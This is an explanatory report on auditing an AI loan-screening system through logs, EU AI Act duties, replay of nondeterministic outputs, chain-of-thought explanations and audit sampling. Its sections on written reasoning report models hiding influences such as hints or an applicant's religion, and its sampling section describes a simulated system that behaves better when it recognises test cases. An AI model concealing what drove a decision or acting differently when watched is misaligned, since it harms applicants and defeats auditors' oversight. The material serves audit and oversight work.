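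These results come from small coding tasks of at most seven minutes, in a sandbox run by a single operator. In the 84-run test, which used three of the five harnesses, the software could not bypass the logging system, whereas a company's staff and software usually have many ways to act outside a logged channel. The method also assumes an honest operator, because whoever controls the ledger could rewrite it. To check the ledger, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every one matched exactly.

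A decision can be wrong even when the ledger matches the decision log. If the lender's document reader misreads a monthly income of €3,400 as €340, both will show €340.

### Second writers for the lender

The lender's decision log could already be checked against several other records. The intake desk registers each application before the screening system receives it, the mailing firm records the letters it sends, and the model provider may keep copies of the calls it receives. The intake desk is independent of the screening system but not of the lender's management. The mailing firm is an outside company, but if the screening system creates the mailing list from its own decision log, an application missing from the log will also be missing from the firm's record. The auditor therefore has to find out how each record is created, as well as who keeps it.

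Suppose the intake register lists 200,000 applications and the decision log covers 199,700. The auditor looks for the other 300 among the letters and in the loan officers' files. If they can't be found, the auditor can still calculate the most they could change the result. Even if all 300 decisions broke policy F-2, they would add only 0.15 percentage points to the failure rate, which might still be within the lender's 1% ceiling. The auditor should report the gap in either case, since the 300 may have something in common, such as a type of document that crashes the system.

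### What EU law requires

The EU's logging duties, which will apply to credit assessment tools from December 2027, are less specific than this. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and helping deployers monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, and not for lending tools. The required contents include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article also doesn't require a second writer, so a log that only the screening system writes could satisfy it.

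According to Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance guide, gives the same minimum for deployers.

Keeping logs for six months is too short for an audit of a whole year. The lender's claim covers 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. If the lender deleted every entry after six months and the auditor arrived on 1 November 2026, the first seven months of entries would be gone, including the decline of 12 March. The lender might have to keep its logs for longer, because Article 19 has a separate rule for providers that are financial institutions subject to governance requirements under EU financial services law. They must keep the logs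 as part of the documentation that this law requires (text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm).

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities and an information model for any AI system. The European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it and addresses the AI Act directly. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard was at the final-draft stage and the European one was at public enquiry. By late September, Zhao found that the international standard was still a final draft and the European one was under approval. CEN lists May 2027 as the European standard's publication date. Companies that follow the European standard will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act, but only once the EU's Official Journal has cited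 it.

The European draft would make some duties more concrete. If the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a missing approval could qualify. But it lets the provider decide how much traceability its system needs. It describes traceability as being able to verify from the logs that the running system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The lender's log could meet that test without containing enough to judge whether a particular decline had a listed ground.

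Outsiders have had trouble following this work. Zhao's survey of logging guidance left out both standards because the researchers could not read them. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

### Privacy, cost and deletion

The weakest objection to full logging for a system like the lender's is probably that it takes too much time and storage. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much a system slows down when it makes sure that each entry survives a crash. If a system announces its decision before writing the entry to disk, a crash in between loses the entry. On one laptop-class processor, a prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second without waiting for the disk and about 240 when it waited,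 with a typical delay of 16 milliseconds. The slower rate could be too slow for a busy advertising system, but it would let the lender log its 200,000 annual decisions in about fourteen minutes. Storage for a second writer is also manageable in principle. The ledger that Dai and colleagues used needed to be only about as large as the records it checked, although their way of storing it took nearly three times as much space.

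Privacy is a more serious problem. A full log of the lender's decisions would contain payslips, bank statements and family debts, and a second writer might hold another copy. Bengio and colleagues point to Google's warning that logs become targets for attackers. Logs can also expose staff, and Ojewale and colleagues caution that accountability should not become a pretext for watching workers. They recommend logging hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access controls. Zhao would limit the second writer to the fields that the decision rule needs. The mailing firm, for example, needs the application number, the date and the type of letter, but not the applicant's income.

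Beshane notes that a hash doesn't keep a value confidential if there are few possible values. There are only about 36,500 dates in a century, so anyone who finds the hash of a date of birth can hash every date and see which one matches. The lender can prevent this by mixing a secret random value into the data before hashing it.

Separating the log from the documents also makes deletion easier. Removing a payslip stored inside a hash-chained log breaks the chain. If the log contains only the payslips' hashes, the lender can delete the payslips when data protection law requires it and the chain will still verify. But the auditor can then no longer check whether a deleted payslip justified the decline. The auditor can use the remaining hash only to confirm that a copy from elsewhere, perhaps from the applicant, is the document the system read.

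A workable compromise for the lender might be to have the auditor select cases every month, before the deletion date, and to keep the full files for those cases until the audit is over. The lender could delete the other files on schedule, leaving log entries with the ground, the configuration and the hashes. This would preserve the evidence for the claim about the whole year while intruding much less on privacy than keeping every file. It would do little for an applicant whose case was not selected and who complains after the deletion date without having kept copies.

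## Can a past decision be reconstructed and explained?

Suppose the applicant whom the lender declined on 12 March disputes the decision. With a good log, the lender can show what happened that day. To repeat the decision, it also needs a working copy of the system. Nobody yet has a reliable way to establish why a language model gave a particular answer, although experiments and the model's own written reasoning offer clues.

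| Task | What someone must have kept | The lender's position (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct: show what happened | Log entry, applicant's documents, retrieved data, prompt, settings, and any filters or trial versions in use that day | Has all of these |
| Replay: make it happen again | All of the above, a model that still runs, details of its serving software and hardware, and the seed of the random number generator | The provider still serves the model but discloses neither the seed nor the hardware |
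| Explain: say why it happened | A system on which the auditor can run variations, and the model's reasoning text | Has only the provider's summary of the reasoning |

The auditor reconstructs the decision by tracing its log entry back to the records behind it. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes logging software that makes this easier by linking each entry to the entries it depended on. Ojewale and colleagues add that a bank needs to know how its feature flags, the switches that turn a new version on for only some users, were set at the time. If the lender was testing a new prompt on a tenth of its applicants in March, the approved configuration alone would not show which prompt this applicant got.

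Reconstruction is often enough to resolve a dispute, because a person can compare the file with policy F-2 without rerunning the model. A replay helps answer other questions, such as whether the applicant got an unfavorable result by chance.

### Why an identical request can get a different answer

A language model calculates a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the serving software then picks one, usually with some randomness. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, most modern serving software picks the token i with the highest value of

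ℓ(i) + T × g(i)

Here ℓ(i) is the model's score for token i, T is a setting called the temperature, and g(i) is a random number generated from a seed. Anyone who has the seed can regenerate the same numbers. At a temperature of zero, the random part disappears and the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because the token scores themselves change slightly. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which numbers are added. The software may split one long sum between several processors when the batch is small, but give each processor a whole sum when it is large. Computers round after every addition, so the order can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 from left to right,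 but to 101 if the two small numbers are added first. A tiny difference can change which token scores highest, and the model bases the rest of its answer on that token.

Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, as concluding that varying server load is the main reason nearly all hosted models behave this way. The lender's answer at 10:14 may therefore have depended on how busy the provider's servers were at that moment. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Many of those texts may have reached the same conclusion, so the figure doesn't measure how often a loan decision would change.

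The model's inputs and settings can change too. The debt register may hold different entries today than it did in March, so the auditor should use the stored extract and not search again. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, uses recorded copies of all live data, and notes that this checks only whether the answer fits the recorded data, not whether the outside source returned them. Hidden settings can also affect the answer. In an early run, Alimoğlu's software picked up the configuration of the computer it was running on, and two honest answers to one question scored 0.95 apart on a measure where about 0.6 later became the limit for "the same answer". A provider can also change a model's weights (its parameters) without changing the model's name, or withdraw the model.

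### What it costs to get the same answer every time

Engineers can remove the effect of batching by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. In 50 trials with a small model, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode produced one. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average in its two better configurations, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

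Making one customer's answer repeatable may also slow down other customers' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a server was handling eleven requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. All eleven had to run through the slower code, and the server's total output fell by 56%.

CoRun keeps the fast code but always gives it a batch of the same size, filling empty places with padding, and processes each customer's prompt separately before the model starts generating an answer. On three large open models, this produced 15% to 324% more output per second than the order-preserving code. Each model gave the same results for 32 test prompts whether run alone or in a batch of 32, although the test covered at most eight tokens per answer. The method suits busy servers, because most of the work is wasted on padding when few requests are active. It guarantees the same answer only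 with the same weights, sampling settings, hardware and software.

An auditor may be able to check a logged answer without reproducing it exactly. Karvonen and colleagues propose keeping the random seed and checking the answer token by token. The auditor feeds the request and the logged answer into a trusted copy of the model and calculates which token the copy would have picked at each position with the same random numbers. Over 98% of tokens matched when the provider had followed the stated settings. When the provider had served a compressed version of the model, with weights stored as 4-bit numbers, the method distinguished it from the uncompressed model almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

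This check requires the weights, which a commercial provider is unlikely to hand over. A cryptographic proof could in principle replace them. Karvonen and colleagues considered such proofs impractical in 2025 because one system needed about 44 minutes per token for a small model. *Sable* (2026) describes a newer system for proving that a model's computation was exact to the last bit. Its verifier compares the proof with a fixed fingerprint of the weights and rejects a proof for any other weights before doing heavy computation.

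Without the seed, an auditor can only compare the logged answer with new ones, which is much weaker evidence. Alimoğlu tested this kind of comparison by setting a limit on how far apart in meaning two answers could be. The test accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But a fabricated answer to the same question passed in 27 of 29 trials, even when it was compared with five new answers. A successful comparison therefore shows only that the system could have given the logged answer.

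### Running one application 50 times

The lender's auditor has neither the seed nor the weights, so the practical option is to submit the application again and count the results. Suppose the auditor does this 50 times under the configuration of 12 March, with the stored register extract, and the system declines it 42 times. The decline rate is 84%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, is

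[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (0.84), n is the number of runs (50), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from 71.5% to 91.7%, which is the range of underlying decline rates reasonably compatible with the 50 results.

The system usually declines this application but sometimes passes it, which is already a finding. Under F-2, the documents either establish a listed ground or they don't, so the system breaks the policy on this file in either roughly 16% or roughly 84% of runs. Someone has to read the file to find out which. The applicant also has reason to think that chance played a part in the decision.

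The re-runs can't establish what produced the original decline. The system made that decision once, and the lender never recorded the seed or the other requests in the batch. Even if all 50 runs had ended in a decline, the original could have resulted from a misreading that none of them repeated. If the provider has changed the model it offers under that name since March, the 84% may not apply to the March system.

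To test whether the applicant's name matters, the auditor changes it and runs the application another 50 times. The name has to change in every payslip, statement and email address, or the system may react to the mismatch. Apart from the name, the register extract should stay the same, because a search for the new name would return somebody else's debts. Suppose the system now declines the application 35 times, or 70%. This is a drop of 14 percentage points, but chance could explain it, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +30 points. If 500 runs of each version gave the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 9 to 19 points.

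The auditor could then conclude that this change of name affects how the current system treats this file. The auditor would need to test several more names to learn whether the system responds to gender, ethnicity or something peculiar to one name. Nobody could say that the applicant would have passed in March under the other name, because the system usually declines the application under either name.

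### Feature attributions and written reasoning

Lenders with simpler scoring models often explain a decision with feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to the result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods, LIME and SHAP, as simple models that imitate a complicated model's behaviour around one case. An attribution might show that existing debt counted more than income. Like the re-runs, it describes how the system responds to changes in its input, and it requires a system to query.

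Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought. This text is another output of the model, even though it reads like a record of the decision. The auditor may not have the original text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the raw reasoning from the summary that a provider may release in its place and from the explanation that users see. A summary can leave out uncertainty and reversals, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

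Researchers can test whether reasoning text discloses an influence by planting one. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, pick out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an auditor who has only the answers would miss most of them. All these rates depend on how the text is classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

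Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found undisclosed influences on models' loan decisions. They gave seven models up to 2,500 synthetic applications in pairs that differed in one attribute. Because they ran each version only once, some decisions could flip by chance, but chance flips should favour each side about equally, so a clear imbalance points to the attribute. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence gave them a minority religion instead of a majority one, but its responses cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Someone who read only one of those responses would have had no reason to suspect that religion had affected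 the decision.

A language model wrote the paired versions, and some may have differed in more than the intended attribute. An automated check removed 42% of the candidate attributes, partly for this reason. The 3.7 points are an average over many files, and a single flipped pair could be due to chance.

Reasoning text may be more reliable when the model needs it to work something out. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, questions they could already answer, along with hints pointing to a wrong answer. Some hints stated the wrong answer outright, and others required a calculation to reach it. All eleven models followed the stated hints more often than chance would explain, frequently without mentioning them. When the hints required a calculation, most models followed them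 without disclosure at a rate close to the level without any hint. Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but almost always disclosed it. For the lender, this suggests that the reasoning is a better guide to how the model added up an applicant's debts than to whether a surname influenced it, because reacting to a surname takes no calculation.

Even incomplete explanations can be informative. Mayne and colleagues took 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from data on subjects such as health and income, and asked 18 models to decide both cases and explain the first decision. Five other models then predicted the second decision, with and without the explanation. The gain is

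(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. It ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 explained that it would stay on course because it should not actively intervene, then chose to swerve when the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

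An auditor can use an explanation to decide what to test. Suppose the provider's summary attributes the decline to monthly debt payments of €1,100. The auditor can lower the payments in the file and rerun it several times. If the decline rate barely changes, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

Reading the reasoning text is a poor substitute for such a test. Li and colleagues had a jury of three AI models review analyses of software vulnerabilities, with the code and a reference answer provided. The jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Li and colleagues ask anyone who relies on reasoning text to state which version of it they used, which links between text, computation and conclusion they tested, and which they assumed.

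### After the provider retires the model

Once the provider stops serving the model, the auditor can still reconstruct decisions, compare them with F-2 and read any reasoning that the lender saved. The auditor can no longer re-run an application or test it with a different name. The auditor could submit the March application to the successor model, and the applicant might want to know the result before applying again, but that result would not be evidence about the March decision.

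If the provider kept the weights, an auditor could resume most of these tests, even years later. To restore the old system, the auditor would also need the serving software, the settings, the lender's prompt, the document reader and any filters, and preferably the same type of hardware. Different hardware would change some tokens, which should matter little for estimating a decline rate but would prevent an exact repeat. If the lender had logged the seeds, the auditor could use the token-by-token check to confirm that the saved model was the one used for last year's decisions.

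A copy of the old model is of little use for a disputed decision without the case file. A lender that has deleted the payslips, for example, can't rerun the case on it. Alimoğlu requires four items for each check: the input, the output, the context (such as retrieved data and the model version) and the rule for comparing answers. If one is missing, the check stops, and the auditor can't tell whether the cause is a refusal to supply it or a technical fault.

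With an open-weight model, the lender can keep a copy. With a closed model, the lender depends on the provider, which could keep the model available for audits or deposit it with a third party that runs tests on request. If the provider will do neither, the lender can test while the model is still in service. As soon as the auditor selects the month's cases, the lender could re-run each one 50 times, test a few changes of name, and store the results with the files. The results would still be available after the model is withdrawn, but nobody could then test a different change.

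## How many decisions must an auditor sample?

If comparing one file with policy F-2 takes 15 minutes, checking all 200,000 of the lender's screening decisions would take 50,000 hours. The auditor instead reads a sample and draws a conclusion about the rest. That conclusion depends on how many files the auditor reads and how the auditor chooses them.

### Drawing from the whole population

The auditor needs a list of every decision in the population. FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international standard on audit sampling, requires evidence that the list is complete. The lender's intake register is a better list than its decision log, which has gaps. The auditor freezes the register at year end, numbers the entries from 1 to 200,000 and draws the sample with a random number generator. The generator's seed should come from something neither the auditor nor the lender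 controls, such as a public lottery held after the freeze. Every decision then has the same chance of selection, and the auditor can calculate what the result implies about the unread decisions. The standard also lets auditors choose items by judgement, but they can't make this calculation from such a sample.

Some of the selected files will be missing. The standard allows the auditor to replace an item only if the test doesn't apply to it, for example because the applicant withdrew before the system decided. If the test does apply and the auditor has no way to carry it out, the item counts as a failure. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version, gives lost documentation as an example. This matters for the 300 applications that have no entry in the lender's decision log. A random sample of 299 has a better than one-in-three chance of including at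 least one of them.

An auditor can't estimate a lender's overall failure rate from a sample that the lender picks. Suppose the lender hands over files for 5,000 of its 200,000 decisions and the auditor finds every one correct. The other 195,000 decisions could all be wrong, so the result can't rule out a failure rate of 97.5%. Sampling at random from the 5,000 files doesn't help either. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves the general point for filters that decide which documents people will review: checking items inside the selected pool can't put an upper limit on the number of errors outside it.

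A company can also distort a sample by misstating the mix of cases it handles. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulated 500 deployments in which the audit sampled cases according to the mix the deployer declared. In 421 deployments, the true failure rate was above the permitted 5%. Their average probability of passing the audit was 0.002 when the deployer declared the mix honestly and 0.457 when it overstated the share of easy cases. The lender could do the same by overstating its share of salaried applicants, whose files are simple. An auditor can avoid relying on the lender's description by drawing cases from the intake register.

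Sampling real decisions also protects against systems that behave better under test. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a system with a true failure rate of 6% recognised every test case and failed 60% less often on those cases. It passed a test-case audit with a 5% limit with probability 0.743, compared with 0.002 when the auditor secretly sampled real traffic. To sample secretly, the auditor chooses positions in the stream of cases before the first case arrives and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list. The commitment hides the list from the system and prevents the auditor from swapping cases after seeing the outcomes. The lender's auditor could commit to a list of register numbers before October and request the selected files each month, before the lender deletes them.

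### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a share e of all decisions is wrong. One randomly chosen decision is correct with probability 1 − e, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The auditor chooses a risk d of wrongly accepting a system whose failure rate is e or higher, and makes the sample large enough that

(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ d, which means n ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − e)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − e) is negative. If the auditor samples n decisions at random and all are correct, the auditor can state with confidence 1 − d that the failure rate is below e. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 decisions, because −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07, which rounds up to 299.

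| Failure rate to rule out | Clean sample needed, 95% confidence | Clean sample needed, 99% confidence | Wrong decisions a year at this rate (lender) | Reading time for the 95% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 10,000 | 15 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 2,000 | 75 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 200 | 749 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 20 | 7,489 hours |

For 95% confidence, the sample size is roughly 3 divided by the rate, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The confidence level describes the sampling method. If the true rate were 1% or more, at most one in twenty samples of 299 decisions would come out clean. A 95% confidence level does not mean there is a 95% chance that this lender's rate is below 1%.

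A clean sample of 299 would support the lender's claim under F-2. The upper bound, meaning the highest failure rate compatible with that sample, is 0.997%, or just under 2,000 wrong decisions in the year. The true number may be far lower, but the auditor can't show that without reading more files.

Proving that failures are rare soon becomes impractical, because showing that the rate is ten times lower requires checking about ten times as many files. A reviewer would need more than four working years to show that the lender makes fewer than 20 wrong decisions a year. The same formula gives the chance of catching a failure. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) use it in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* to plan audits that test whether researchers understand the work their AI tools produced. If 25% of audits would end in failure, 17 random audits have a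 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but at a failure rate of 5% it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. When failure rates are low, Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors also look for warning signs, which finds failures sooner but doesn't measure how common they are.

A cleverer sampling method can't reduce the sample below a certain size. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this for any audit whose guarantee holds wherever the errors lie, including one that uses each result to choose the next item. For the lender's 1% ceiling, an audit that almost always passes a flawless system must read at least about 95 decisions on average. The simple random sample needs about three times that.

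Population size has little effect on the number of files an auditor must sample unless the sample is a large share of the population. When the auditor draws files without replacement, the exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the files already removed. To show that at most 1% of decisions were wrong, the auditor needs 196 clean files from a population of 500, 298 from 200,000, and 299 from 20 million. At the 0.01% level, using the hypergeometric calculation would spare the lender's auditor more than 3,000 files, though about 26,600 would remain.

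The auditor can also use the rule to work out how many extra reviews the 300 applications missing from the log require. If all 300 decisions were wrong, the ceiling would allow 1,700 wrong decisions among the other 199,700, or 0.85%. Ruling out a higher rate takes 351 clean files instead of 299, so the lender's poor record-keeping adds 52 reviews.

### When some sampled decisions are wrong

One wrong decision among 299 doesn't show that the lender's failure rate is above 1%, but it does mean that the sample no longer supports the claim. To find the new upper bound, the auditor looks for the failure rate p at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance. With k failures in n decisions, p is the solution of

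Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = d

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i decisions out of n. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is exact in the sense that its risk of error never exceeds d, whatever the sample size, although it is often a little cautious. With k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure rule. For 299 decisions, the upper bound is 1.58% with one failure, 2.09% with two and 2.57% with three.

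The auditor can calculate a lower bound in the same way, by finding the error rate at which a result this bad or worse would have a 5% chance. This bound exceeds 1% once seven of the 299 decisions are wrong. Under the lender's decision rule, the sample therefore supports the claim if no decisions are wrong, contradicts it if seven or more are, and leaves it undecidable if one to six are.

That is a wide gap, and a good lender could easily land in it. If the true failure rate were 0.5%, half the permitted level, only 22% of samples of 299 would be clean. A larger sample with room for a few failures gives such a lender a fairer chance without raising the risk of accepting a bad system:

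| Failures permitted | Sample size for a 1% ceiling | Chance of support if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of support if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | over 99% | 57% |
| 12 | 1,941 | over 99% | 82% |

The auditor has to choose one of these plans before reading any files. An auditor might otherwise start with 299 files, find one failure, and continue to 473, the size at which one failure would be acceptable. Each plan alone has a 5% risk of accepting a system with a failure rate of exactly 1%. Being willing to use both raises that risk to 7.6%, and being willing to go on to 628 after a second failure raises it to 9.3%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow an auditor to extend a sample as results come in, but only under a rule that was fixed beforehand and has a known overall error risk. If the lender repairs its system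 after a failed audit, the auditor has to test the repair on new files.

### Why accountants often use smaller samples

Financial auditors plan samples in much the same way when they test a control. The method is called attribute sampling because each item either has the required attribute or lacks it. The auditor sets a limit, which FRC calls the tolerable rate of deviation, and seeks appropriate assurance that the actual rate doesn't exceed it. The lender's 1% ceiling is a limit of this kind. The auditor also estimates an expected rate, from knowledge of the control or from a few trial items. The closer the expected rate is to the tolerable rate, the larger the sample has to be, as in the last column of the table above. If the expected rate is unacceptably high, the auditor normally doesn't test the control.

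Accountants' samples are often much smaller than 299, partly because accountants tolerate higher failure rates. A guide from the vendor ciferi gives a typical tolerable rate of 5% to 10% and a confidence level of 90% or 95%. With no failures expected, the formula gives 22 items for a 10% rate at 90% confidence, and 59 for a 5% rate at 95% confidence. Accountants can accept such small samples because they seldom rely on the control test alone and also check the transactions and balances that the control is supposed to protect.

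The other reason is stability. The guide suggests a sample of one for a control that runs once a year, which is the whole population, and usually two for a quarterly control. Two clean quarters give no statistical assurance about the other two, so the auditor relies on knowing that the same people followed the same procedure each time, or that the same program ran unchanged. If a conventional program correctly rejects one application with no signature, it will reject the next one too, as long as nobody changes the code. But a language model reading payslips can read one layout correctly and misread another, and may give two different answers for the same file, so the lender's auditor has to sample the decisions themselves.

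FRC lets the auditor treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", even though audited companies often describe embarrassing errors as one-offs. The auditor must first do extra work that shows with a high degree of certainty that the error doesn't represent the rest. If several errors share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may examine every item with that feature. For example, if three wrong declines all involve handwritten payslips, the lender's auditor should check the other applications with handwritten payslips.

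The standard separates sampling risk from other risks of a wrong conclusion, such as a reviewer misjudging a file. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk. All the numbers in this section assume that reviewers judge every sampled decision correctly.

### Small groups and stratified sampling

The overall failure rate can be low even when the rate in one part of the population is high. The lender's claim covers both wrongful declines and applications that the system passed but should have declined. Suppose the system declined 40,000 applications and passed 160,000. If all 2,000 permitted errors were declines, the system would be wrong about one declined applicant in twenty, and the claim would still be true. A sample of 299 would contain about 60 declines. Even if all of them were correct, the upper bound on the error rate among declines would be 4.9%.

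The problem is worse for small groups. deVadoss calculated what happens when a group that makes up 1% of cases has a failure rate of 15% and everyone else has a rate of 2%. The data are synthetic, but the arithmetic applies to any system with these rates. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 15% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.13%. The audit samples 400 cases, which on average include only four from the group. With a 5% limit on the failure rate and a 2.5% risk of error, it passes a system with up to 11 failures in the sample. This system passes with probability 0.849, although the group's failure rate is three times the limit.

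Enlarging the sample to 1,600 raises the probability of a pass to nearly 1. A pass is correct because the overall rate is below 5%, but the audit measures only the average across all applicants. If a group's rate is acceptable, an auditor needs 312 cases from that group for an 80% chance of confirming that its rate is below the limit. The auditor would have to read about 31,200 cases to find that many from a group that makes up 1% of all cases, or 3,120 for a group that makes up 10%.

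Stratified sampling avoids most of this extra work. The auditor divides the population into groups, or strata, then draws a random sample from each. If the lender's records identify the members of the small group, the auditor in deVadoss's example can sample 312 of them directly. To test the lender's own 1% ceiling in a group of 2,000 applicants, the auditor would need 265 clean files, slightly fewer than 299 because the group is small.

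An auditor needs roughly one full sample for every group. The samples must be larger if all the conclusions are to hold together, since each extra bound is another chance to be wrong. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the permitted error among the bounds. With ten bounds at 1% and an overall confidence of 95%, each bound needs 528 clean items. For ten groups of applicants, the auditor would have to read 5,280 files, which would take 1,320 hours, compared with 75 hours for the overall claim.

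The auditor also has to weight each stratum by its size when calculating the overall failure rate. Suppose 30 of 299 sampled decisions in the small group are wrong, and none of the 299 sampled from the rest of the population. Pooling the samples would give a failure rate of 5%, which is far too high for the lender as a whole. Weighting by group size gives 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.1%, but this overall figure doesn't show the 10% failure rate in the small group.

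Stratification works only for groups the auditor can identify before drawing the sample. Lenders may have no record of an applicant's ethnicity or disability, in which case the auditor must read thousands of files or find the information elsewhere. The auditor should also set the list of groups before seeing the results. Anyone who tries enough combinations of age, postcode and occupation afterwards will find one that looks terrible by chance, and a company could search the same way for groupings that look fine. deVadoss advises regulators to pay for stratified audits where decisions affect individuals, or else to state plainly that the guarantee covers only the average.

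### Cases that resemble each other

All these formulas assume independent draws. Auditors lose that independence when they build test cases from templates, or when they save effort by choosing 50 loan brokers and reading 20 files from each. If the system misreads the form in one of a broker's files, it will probably misread it in the other 19, so those files add less information than the first.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For clusters of m cases and a correlation r between the outcomes of cases in the same cluster, it is

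1 + (m − 1) × r

Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would carry about the same information. For example, 1,000 test applications from 50 templates, 20 from each, with a correlation of 0.2 within templates, have a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so they are worth about 1,000 / 4.8 ≈ 208 independent cases. If all 1,000 are correct, an auditor who treats them as independent would report an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. With 208 independent cases, the bound would be about 1.4%, which is above the lender's ceiling. The conversion is rough because the design effect describes the spread of an average, not the exact chance of seeing no failures.

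Adding more cases per template hardly helps. With 100 cases from each of the 50 templates, the auditor has 5,000 cases that are worth about 240 independent ones, and adding more from the same templates would never raise that number above 250. Spreading the original 1,000 cases over 250 templates, four from each, would make them worth 625. The auditor also needs an estimate of the correlation, which can't come from a sample with no failures. Earlier tests of the same system may help. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to count each template as one case.

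A simple random draw from the intake register doesn't have this problem, even if the lender's errors cluster around certain brokers or a bad week in March. Every file has the same chance of selection regardless of its neighbours, so the bound for that year's decisions holds. Clustering would matter if someone used the result to predict next year's failure rate, when the brokers and their forms may be different.

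### Utah's staged trials of AI prescribing

Nolla Health's AI system has been issuing initial prescriptions for acne treatments in Utah since autumn 2026, under three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details. In the first stage, limited to 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, physicians review a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

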